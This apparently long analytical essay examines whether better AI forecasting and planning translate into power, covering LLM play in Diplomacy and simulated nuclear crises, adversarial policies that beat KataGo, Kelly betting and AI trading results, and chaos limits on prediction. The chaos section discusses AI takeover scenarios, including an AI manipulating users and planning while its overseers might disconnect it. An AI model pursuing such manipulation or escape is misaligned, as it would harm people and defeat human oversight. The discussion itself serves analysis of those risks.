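Meta's program Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later separated Cicero's tactics from its communication in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and found that its strength lay in tactics. Limiting the program to very basic messages, or to none, hardly affected its score, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*. Human players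 were better than Cicero at lying and persuading.

Cicero needed special training on human games. General-purpose language models were far behind in early 2025, when *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that only three of those it tested could finish even a minimal version of Diplomacy. A few months later, Duffy, Paech and colleagues got small models through complete games, largely by describing the board more clearly (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). They then had a range of models play France 20 times each against six copies of one small model. Larger models generally did better, though 6–14% of the models' orders were invalid.

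Results depended heavily on the prompt. The small model Devstral won three games out of ten as France with the basic prompt, and nine out of ten with one that told it to attack and described holding still as a wasted turn. Negotiation may have held back the best player, OpenAI's o3. It clearly outscored a rival model, Kimi-K2, when nobody could send messages, but the gap nearly vanished when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies. None of these games included human players. *PieArena* (2026), which tests negotiation alone, finds that leading language agents perform at the level of business-school students but are still weak in robustness and trustworthiness.

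*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to the situations in which a state might rely on an AI strategist. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

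Predictive accuracy explained little of who won. In games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games, yet their predictions were similarly accurate. On a scale up to 1,000, Claude's average error was 85 points and GPT-5.2's was 97. GPT-5.2 struggled because it tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression and kept holding back. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six out of eight and Claude won two out of six.

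The losers often understood their opponent's past behaviour well. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it said it would, predicted an all-out conventional mobilization, and lost when GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Both models had learned what GPT-5.2 usually did, but they needed to know what it would do when it was about to lose, which is closer to a causal question.

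The models' list of actions included eight concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games, even when losing badly. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the reversal. Each model played only a handful of games under either condition, and the models faced only one another.

### Superhuman play

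Programs trained for a single game are much stronger. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag without knowing which of the other's pieces is which. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and humans remained better than programs through years of well-funded industrial research. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ataraxos, a program trained for a few thousand dollars, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which could not adapt to him.

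Ataraxos follows the planning loop literally. One neural network predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. The program then tries candidate moves against a sample of those predictions, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did best. It repeats this after the opponent replies. It learned to judge positions by playing against itself in a simulator that runs millions of moves per second.

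Superhuman players can still lose quite often. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for a week on four graphics processors to play an online war game in which players also have incomplete information. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings on the public ladder over two months. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, so they won 26% and 36% of their games against it. A state that lost even a quarter of its wars would not dominate the world for long.

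### Beating a superhuman Go program

A player that is superhuman on average can also have a weakness that a much worse player can reliably exploit. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it, using 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour.

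The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur.

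KataGo's developer responded by training the program on positions from the attack, which stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved program. They also tried a stronger defence, in which attacker and defender took turns learning from each other for nine rounds. The table gives some of the results, including one from *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the same website.

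| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (2023 version) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
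| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences helped, especially when KataGo searched more deeply, but none stopped every new attack. Switching KataGo to a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

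A rival therefore might not need a better strategist to defeat a superhuman one, but it would need something to practise on. The attackers trained with access to a copy of KataGo, and the original attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs it had not trained on. Keeping an AI strategist secret would offer some protection, but less against people who understood the attackers' method, since people have used it to beat several other programs.

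### What games leave out

Stratego and Diplomacy have much in common with politics and war, including hidden information, bluffing and opponents who plan. But the rules of a game never change, and they determine what follows from any combination of moves, so a program has much of the causal knowledge that forecasters of real events struggle to get. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work on strategic problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Building one for a trade war would require knowing how governments, firms and voters respond to moves that nobody has tried, which is what the planner needs to find out in the first place.

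Games are also quick and easy to restart. The Generals.io simulator produces over 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor, while a cabinet may face one nuclear crisis in a generation and cannot replay it. Fixed rules limit what opponents can do in a game. KataGo's attackers found ways to win even though they could only place a stone or pass. A hostile state has more options, such as recruiting allies, bribing officials or inventing a weapon.

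The simulation also recorded wins that few governments would accept as victories. Two of the games that GPT-5.2 won against Gemini ended in full-scale nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other, and random accidents in the simulation escalated both to full-scale war.

Tests of strategic judgement outside games are still mostly proposals. The forum essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* suggests asking AI systems to predict how particular experts would answer a strategic question after long deliberation. This would be practical and could show that a system had reached expert level. But because it rewards agreement with the experts, it would penalise a system for giving better answers than theirs.

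## How a predictive edge becomes money, power or victory

Premise 3 holds that better plans yield growing gains against opponents who respond. How fast the gains grow depends on the contest. A predictive edge helps a trader who reinvests winnings, an army in a war of attrition, and a player guessing an opponent's next move, but simple models of these contests show that the size of the benefit differs greatly.

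### Compounding

Suppose a trader can bet at even odds, so that a win doubles the stake and a loss forfeits it. The odds imply a 50% chance of winning, but the trader knows that the true chance, p, is 55%. The trader stakes a fraction f of all capital on every bet. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the logarithm of capital grows on average by

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

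per bet. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed in 1956 that the stake with the highest g also gives the fastest long-run growth. At even odds that stake is f = 2p − 1, which is 10% here, and g is then about 0.005. After 1,000 bets, the trader's capital has typically grown about 150-fold. Luck still matters, and about 6% of such traders would end up with less than they started with.

The growth rate, g, is roughly proportional to the square of the edge. If the true chance were 60%, g would be about 0.02, four times as high as at 55%. If it were 52.5%, the same 1,000 bets would multiply capital only about 3.5 times.

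The size of the stake matters as much as the forecast. A trader who correctly forecasts a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet will roughly break even over many bets if they stake 20% of their capital each time, and will almost certainly lose nearly everything if they stake 30%.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a version of the formula that applies to imperfect forecasters:

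g = D(truth, price) − D(truth, forecast)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities is from the true ones. Capital grows only if the forecast is closer to the truth than the market price is. If the true chance is 55%, a trader who puts it at 60% is about as wrong as a market that puts it at 50%, and so earns nothing.

The 150-fold gain also requires other people to keep accepting bets at the same odds, but buying pushes prices up. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, has a true value of 55 cents and sells for 50 cents, and its price rises by one cent for every 1,000 contracts bought. The trader should stop after 5,000 contracts, when the price reaches 55 cents, having paid an average of 52.5 cents for an expected profit of $125. That profit is the same whether the trader has $100,000 or $10 billion, so once a trader has more capital than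 the market can absorb, gains from successive bets add up instead of compounding.

Many markets are small enough for this to happen early. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two large exchanges, that cover risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures. Their median total trading volume is $82,000. A trader with a million dollars who followed the 10% rule would want to stake more than that on a single bet.

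### Contests of attrition

In the next model, known as gambler's ruin, two sides fight a series of rounds, and the loser of each round gives one unit of resources to the winner. The contest ends when one side has nothing left. Let p be the better forecaster's chance of winning a round, i the number of units it starts with and N the total held by both sides. With r = (1 − p)/p, its chance of winning the whole contest is

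P = (1 − rⁱ)/(1 − rᴺ)

If the better forecaster wins 52% of rounds and starts with 25 of the 50 units, it wins the contest about 88% of the time. If it starts with only 5 units, it wins the contest about 34% of the time, compared with 10% if it had no edge. To reach 88% from 5 units, it would have to win about 60% of rounds.

The share of resources at risk in each round also matters. The table shows the same two starting positions, half and a tenth of all resources, with a 52% chance of winning each round. When there are more units in total, each round puts a smaller share of them at risk.

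| Total units | Chance of prevailing with half | Chance of prevailing with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 14% |
| 50 | 88% | 34% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

A weak but skilful side should therefore prefer many small clashes, while a stronger but less skilful opponent should try to force a few big ones. But many small clashes take longer, which gives the stronger side more time to find out what it is doing wrong. The contest lasts about 11,000 rounds on average if the weaker side starts with 50 of 500 units, compared with about 300 if it starts with 5 of 50.

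In the attrition model, a large edge can make up for a much smaller starting force. If the better forecaster won 74% of rounds, as the Generals.io program did against one of its strongest human opponents, it would win the whole contest more than 99% of the time when starting with 5 of the 50 units. But Generals.io players start each game on equal terms, while in most wars the bigger army is also more likely to win each battle. The model leaves that out, so it overstates the small side's chances.

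### Opponents who randomise

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One of them, the predictor, wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. If the opponent plays heads with probability h, a predictor who always plays heads gains an average of h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1 points a round. That is 0.2 points a round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds, when the opponent plays heads 60% of the time. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, the predictor averages zero, however intelligent it is.

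This is a case of the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem applies to any two-player game with a finite number of options in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player can choose, often partly at random, in a way that limits its average loss to a fixed amount, even if the other player knows the exact probabilities.

Randomising also works when some options are better than others. Suppose an attacker can land on a good beach, worth 3 points, or a poor one, worth 1, but gains nothing if the defender is guarding the beach they choose. If the attacker always picks the good beach, a defender who notices will guard it, and the attacker will get nothing. If the attacker instead chooses at random, picking the good beach a quarter of the time, they average 0.75 points whichever beach the defender guards.

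However, the theorem does not protect against a predictor who learns the choice itself. A player who can see how the opponent's coin landed wins a full point every round, even if the coin is fair. An army may choose its beach by lottery, but it then has to load ships, print maps and brief officers, and each of these steps can reveal the choice. Randomising would not stop an AI system that was good at reading such signs, because the system would be doing something closer to espionage than to predicting habits.

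The theorem also applies only to pure conflict. In trade or alliance-building, both sides can gain, so a better planner may do well without exploiting anyone's predictable behaviour.

### Whether large bets make small edges decisive

A slight advantage in prediction produces gains slowly when bets are small, but it may become decisive through leverage, meaning bets that are very large relative to the bettor's resources. For example, an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might use that day for an invasion that decides the war.

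One good forecast can be worth more than a thousand others, but a larger bet raises the payoff without raising the chance of winning. A trader who stakes everything on each bet, with a 55% chance of doubling the stake, has about a 0.25% chance of winning ten in a row and multiplying the original capital by 1,024. Otherwise the trader loses everything. Similarly, a state that stakes its survival on a 55% chance of victory has a 45% chance of destruction. Leaders who are already losing might take that bet, but a government in a comfortable position has little reason to.

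Leverage is more convincing when the forecaster has a large edge on the one big question. If the attacker is nearly certain that the storm will clear and the defender is nearly certain that it won't, the attacker is not relying on a 55% chance. This argument assumes a forecaster that is much better than its rivals on a few crucial questions, rather than slightly better on average.

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, has shown that leverage can magnify both gains and losses. The fund is managed by people and bets heavily on AI companies. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, when those leveraged investments triggered margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, 2026).

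BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that the fund nearly collapsed in July and had to sell a large part of its public shares to the trading firm Citadel, yet was still up 88.5% for the year through September. That gain and the 65% third-quarter loss imply that $100 invested in January had grown to about $539 by the end of June and fallen to about $189 by the end of September.

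*Nicht schon wieder* (Klotter, 2026) gives a much worse figure, a 92% loss of value in 2026. That figure seems to come from regulatory filings that list only certain public holdings, so it may count shares the fund sold as losses. Aschenbrenner has since told investors that the fund will accept volatility but never "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong". This is close to Kelly's reason for limiting the stake.

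### What AI traders have earned

The most striking reported gain resembles the growth in the compounding model. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Theo Summer, who later co-founded the forecasting company Preseen, turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal led an investment in Preseen and so has an interest in its success. The gain is about 54,000-fold, or a doubling every two weeks. At a growth rate of 0.005 per bet, it would take about 2,200 bets, or ten a day, which is easy for software.

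Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether he could turn his $2 million into $200 billion in another seven months. He said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Limited market depth and copying had stopped the compounding within a year, at a sum that would not buy much influence over a government. Summer's result is also a single case that became known because it succeeded, and attempts that lose the first $35 usually go unreported.

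The founder of another company, FutureSearch, told Astral Codex Ten that its portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%. The portfolio was market-neutral, meaning its value should not depend on whether shares in general rise or fall. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a test on Kalshi that places no real trades but uses the actual orders on the exchange to work out how many contracts the company could have bought at each price.

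General-purpose models have done much worse when trading on their own. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a series of four two-week contests in which eight AI systems traded US technology shares, each starting every contest with $10,000. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. The systems traded too much and made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

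Grady and colleagues had five models from early 2026 bet on a full season of English Premier League football, using detailed statistics and real bookmakers' odds. All five lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit. The best model, GPT-5.4, lost 7.9%. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task harder, but the models lost mainly because their forecasts were worse than the odds. They also managed their money poorly, which added to the losses. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for Kelly stakes but never managed to use it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

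A forecaster can have a better Brier score than the market and still lose money betting against it. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) show this in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* with an example that has three possible outcomes. The true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster puts them at 64%, 32% and 4%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better Brier score. A forecaster who bets by Kelly's rule loses 28% of the stake on average, because the rule sets bets as if the forecast were correct and so puts too little on the third outcome. Growth under Kelly betting depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and by that measure the forecaster is further from the truth than the market.

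Gu and colleagues prove that another rule turns a better Brier score into expected profit if the market is liquid enough. Under this rule, the trader buys or sells each contract in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. In the example, the rule makes money from the same forecast, mainly by selling the overpriced first outcome. On thousands of archived markets, it would have earned Claude Fable 5 a 29% return, assuming its trades did not move prices.

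In a live test, Gemini 3 used a version of the rule to turn $200 into $360.67 on Kalshi in 26 days. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm. The $200 stake was also far too small to show what happens when a trader's own orders move the market.

Larger markets allow larger stakes, but more skilled traders compete in them. The hedge fund Bridgewater has an AI system managing $4.5 billion. The German financial site Finanzen.net reports in *Bridgewater* (2026) that the system beats the market but not the firm's human managers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simulated AI analyst that would have beaten 93% of fund managers between 1990 and 2020. The simulation had no rivals using the same method. If many funds had used the method, their trades would have moved prices and removed much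 of the gain.

Sometimes the better forecast is public. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that betting on the leading statistical election model's forecasts could not have made a profit against the market in 2020 and would have lost money in 2024. A trader who used Polymarket's public prices as forecasts and bet on Kalshi would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest, but would have lost money on the races for governor. With so few elections, luck could explain either result.

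### Midway and Crete

Predictive edges in war can be much larger. In spring 1942, US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of Japan's naval messages, which mentioned a coming attack on a place called "AF". They suspected AF was the American base at Midway. The base took their suggestion and announced by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz then knew the target, the approximate date and much of the Japanese plan, and positioned three aircraft carriers north-east of Midway.

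The Japanese fleet attacked Midway on 4 June without knowing that American carriers were there. It lost all four of its carriers, and the United States lost one. Foreknowledge had put the American ships in the right place, but it did not win the fight by itself. American torpedo bombers attacked first and suffered terrible losses without scoring a hit. One group of dive-bombers found the fleet only because its leader followed a lone Japanese destroyer. The two sides also had fairly similar numbers of aircraft, so Nimitz did not need his foreknowledge to make up for a much weaker force.

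A year earlier, the Allied defenders of Crete also knew in advance that German paratroopers would attack the island's airfields around 20 May 1941, because British codebreakers had read German air force messages. The defenders outnumbered the attackers, and German intelligence had badly underestimated the garrison. Germany still took the island in less than two weeks.

The defenders could do little with what they knew. Many had just escaped from mainland Greece without their heavy weapons, radios were scarce, and Germany controlled the air. On the first night, the battalion holding the hill above Maleme airfield lost contact with some of its companies and withdrew. German transport aircraft were soon landing reinforcements at the airfield.

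Historians disagree about why the Allied commander, Bernard Freyberg, did not defend Maleme more strongly. Some argue that he misread the intelligence and worried too much about an invasion by sea. Others argue that he could not move troops there without revealing that Britain had broken the code. Either explanation is a reason for caution about premise 3, because an excellent forecast may not help a commander who misreads it or cannot act on it without revealing its source.

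In both battles, the edge also came from reading the enemy's messages, which is like seeing the opponent's coin rather than predicting the choice from the opponent's habits. The battles therefore cannot show how much a commander would gain from better reasoning about information both sides have.

### When an edge accumulates

A small edge grows most reliably over many separate decisions. A large company or a government makes thousands of decisions a year about contracts, hiring, advertising and negotiations, while wars and nuclear crises are too rare for an edge to build up this way. An AI system that slightly improved each of those routine decisions could produce the steady growth that premise 3 requires.

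Fast feedback helps a planner correct mistakes before they compound. In the football experiment, runs that kept updating their models and strategies lost 11% on average, while runs that never did so lost 70%. Part of the difference may be because stronger AI models were also more likely to adapt. A grand strategy that takes a decade to succeed or fail offers few chances to learn this way.

Leverage speeds up an actor's gains if the actor can survive being wrong. Secrecy lets the actor keep using the same advantage, but success is hard to hide. A trader's purchases move the price towards the trader's forecast, so other people can benefit from the forecast without knowing how the trader made it. A company that keeps winning contracts gives its competitors a reason to study its bids.

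Opponents must also be unable to copy the method or randomise their own behaviour. Some cannot randomise because they have few realistic options. Germany, for example, needed an airfield to supply its troops on Crete, and the island had only three. Others have more options but are constrained by public plans, long supply chains or the habits of a large organisation.

An actor that plans better than its rivals tends to have more chances to profit if it makes many quick decisions, but those decisions also give rivals more evidence to learn from. If it makes a few large bets instead, rivals get less warning, but its results depend more on luck. The actor could escape this trade-off if its edge grew faster than rivals could copy it, or if it gained enough from a few early successes to stop them from catching up.

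## What chaos rules out and what it leaves open

A planner that wants its advantage to grow for years may need to forecast years ahead. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so nobody can forecast the details far ahead. Some writers argue that chaos therefore limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent planner could do.

### The prediction horizon

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the popular example of a butterfly whose wing flap in Argentina causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later. In an otherwise identical world without the butterfly, there would be no tornado. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and it does not require randomness. The laws of motion may fix exactly what follows from each starting state, but nobody can measure that state exactly.

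Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t the error is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is the typical error of a guess based on past averages, then T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than that guess.

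Better measurement reduces the initial error δ, but the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in several AI weather models double about every 33 to 37 hours. A doubling time of 35 hours gives a λ of about 0.475 per day. At that rate, a forecaster whose initial error is 1% of the tolerable error can forecast 9.7 days ahead. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds 4.8 days. Doubling the horizon to 19.4 days therefore takes a 100-fold improvement, and doubling it again takes a further 10,000-fold improvement.

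*Predictability*, a physics review, calls this formula too naive for realistic systems, partly because λ is an average rate that applies only to extremely small errors. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* lets the growth rate depend on the size of the error and adds up the time an error spends at each size. Small errors usually grow faster than large ones, so the horizon is longer than the simple formula implies. However, better measurement may extend the horizon even less than the formula implies.

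Turbulent fluids are an extreme case. In *Predictability in the large*, the growth rate of an error of size δ is proportional to 1/δ², so the forecast horizon, the time an initial error δ takes to reach the tolerable error Δ, is proportional to Δ² − δ². A forecaster whose initial error is a tenth of the tolerable error has 99% of the horizon that a perfect measurement would give.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

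Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies this reasoning to pinball. A ball bounces among three round disks without losing speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

Two possible paths for the ball start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface's angle differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the next disk they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d. The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

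Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million. An uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one path hits the centre of the disk, the other misses it. In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5 per bounce, so a measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the horizon by ln 1000/ln 5, or about four bounces.

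AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the best possible precision, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, that principle alone would allow a precision about ten million times finer. But this would extend the prediction by only ten bounces, so the conclusion barely changes.

A pinball player can score highly without predicting how the ball will move among the disks, which is the only prediction the limit of twelve bounces applies to. AI Impacts' own account of expert play suggests this. Experts catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers, and they avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. AI Impacts also infers that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently, but that does not follow.

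### Long chains of exact predictions

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the idea to a type of AI takeover story. In the story, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with the construction of nanofactories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could plan this, because at some point the chain will depend on a chaotic process that nobody can predict.

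The argument succeeds against that plan. Even without chaos, if the planner could predict each of 50 events in a chain with 95% confidence, the whole chain would go as planned only about 8% of the time. However, AI Impacts accepts that few people's concerns about AI depend on such a scenario.

*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) extends the argument more tentatively to brains. It reviews experiments in which single neurons and small networks behaved chaotically. For instance, neurons in the retina respond chaotically when a light flashes more than 15 times a second. Recordings of normal activity across the whole brain are ambiguous, because complicated chaos looks much like noise. The clearest case is an epileptic seizure, in which errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and so grow at least a millionfold in ten seconds.

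If ordinary thought is chaotic, even a nearly perfect simulation of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original, so an AI system could not test a thousand remarks on the simulation and choose one that was certain to work. Heninger and Johnson (2023) suggest in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

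Most persuasion does not require predicting someone's thoughts from one second to the next. A fraudster who claims to be calling from a bank only needs to know that people fear losing their savings. AI Impacts acknowledges that much human behaviour is predictable, and one of its examples suggests that a stimulus can reduce chaos. Neurons that process smell in rabbits normally fire chaotically, but they switch to a regular pattern when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. A manipulator might be able to use familiar cues to make people more predictable, although the rabbit experiments don't show this.

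### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Researchers have studied the limits of prediction especially closely in weather forecasting. According to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of about one day per decade. Heninger and Johnson guess that progress has been steady because forecasters have applied exponentially more computing power to a problem that gets exponentially harder.

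Meteorologists have long put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. By one 2019 estimate, reducing the error in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics and polar regions to about 15 days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the model, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 runs with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

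The method can't produce real forecasts, because it requires data on the weather that actually followed. Some of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

Another reason for caution is that AI weather models lack the mechanism that supposedly sets the two-week limit. In physics-based models, very small errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so reducing them further extends the forecast range only slightly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI models trained in the usual way do not show this rapid growth. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) tested four recent models and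 found that they also have trouble reproducing it.

If the burst matters in the real atmosphere, GraphCast may make month-long forecasts look more achievable than they are. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. If so, the models lose little by leaving the burst out. Experiments with AI models alone cannot settle this.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing burst of error growth to training data that leave out small, fast movements of the air. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Errors in the one-hour version grew rapidly, as they do in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The 24-hour version showed no such growth, and its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. Leaving out fine detail can therefore help a forecaster predict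 the large features of a chaotic system.

### What a planner can do without exact forecasts

One reply to AI Impacts is that if chaos made planning impossible, it would also have stopped humans from reaching the Moon. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos rules out superhuman planning in general, but it doesn't show that an AI could carry out the plan that starts with a tone of voice, because humans can't carry out that plan either.

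Chaos theory does not settle the harder question of how much useful regularity humans have not yet found. AI Impacts itself says that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. It doubts Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's claim that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

An AI strategist also needs only better predictions than its rivals, not perfect ones. If it could measure a system 1,000 times more accurately than they could, and errors doubled every 35 hours, it could predict the system 14.5 days further ahead. Two extra weeks of weather forecasts could be very valuable to an army but almost worthless to a company choosing where to build a factory.

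A planner can also rely on averages, which may be predictable when individual events are not. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years. Some broke down, but the most stable ones, including Aurora, kept a realistic cycle of seasons throughout. When the researchers started Aurora from random noise instead of real weather, it produced realistic weather that followed a different path each time. Aurora gets the seasons partly from its input date. When the researchers started it with January weather but a June date, it moved to June weather within days. Similarly, real seasons are predictable because they depend on the Earth's orbit.

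Averages can support a strategy in the same way. Suppose a planner needs the help of one official and can approach 20, each with a 20% chance of agreeing. The planner does not know which of them will agree, but if their decisions are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will. The plan is still risky, since about 16 officials will refuse and any of them might report the approach.

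Heninger and Johnson point out that a chaotic system's averages are not always predictable. Its pattern of behavior may change unpredictably, or it may have several possible patterns and settle into one depending on how it starts. A planner who learned how 20 officials behave in peacetime might be wrong about all of them after a revolution.

### Steering instead of predicting

A planner that can keep intervening needs to predict only as far as its next intervention. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce and bring it back to within 0.1 mm of the intended path. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, and the player could keep reducing it to 0.1 mm indefinitely. Without the nudges, an error of 0.1 mm would grow larger than the radius of a disk after four bounces.

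AI Impacts gives two conditions for this kind of control. The planner must be able to influence the system in the same way the disturbances do, and it must act before the errors grow too large. A planner might partly control the weather by seeding clouds, if it adjusted the seeding every day. It could not fully control a brain in which the important disturbances came from the motion of single atoms, because it would have no way to influence those atoms.

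Sensitive dependence can even help a planner that knows the system's state well, because small pushes have large effects. But in politics and war, others are pushing too, and a rival that reacts faster can undo each push. The planner also keeps control only while it has access to the system. If a company disconnects an AI adviser halfway through a plan, the adviser can no longer correct errors as they grow.

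### When short forecasts are enough

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, study how far ahead an adaptable actor needs to see. In their model, the actor chooses a position, X, in every period, such as the level of a tax. The best position, θ, changes over time in ways the actor can forecast but not influence. The loss in each period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

The first term penalizes being badly adapted to current conditions. The second penalizes changing position, and it penalizes one large change more than several small ones. A high α therefore gives the actor a reason to look ahead and start moving early.

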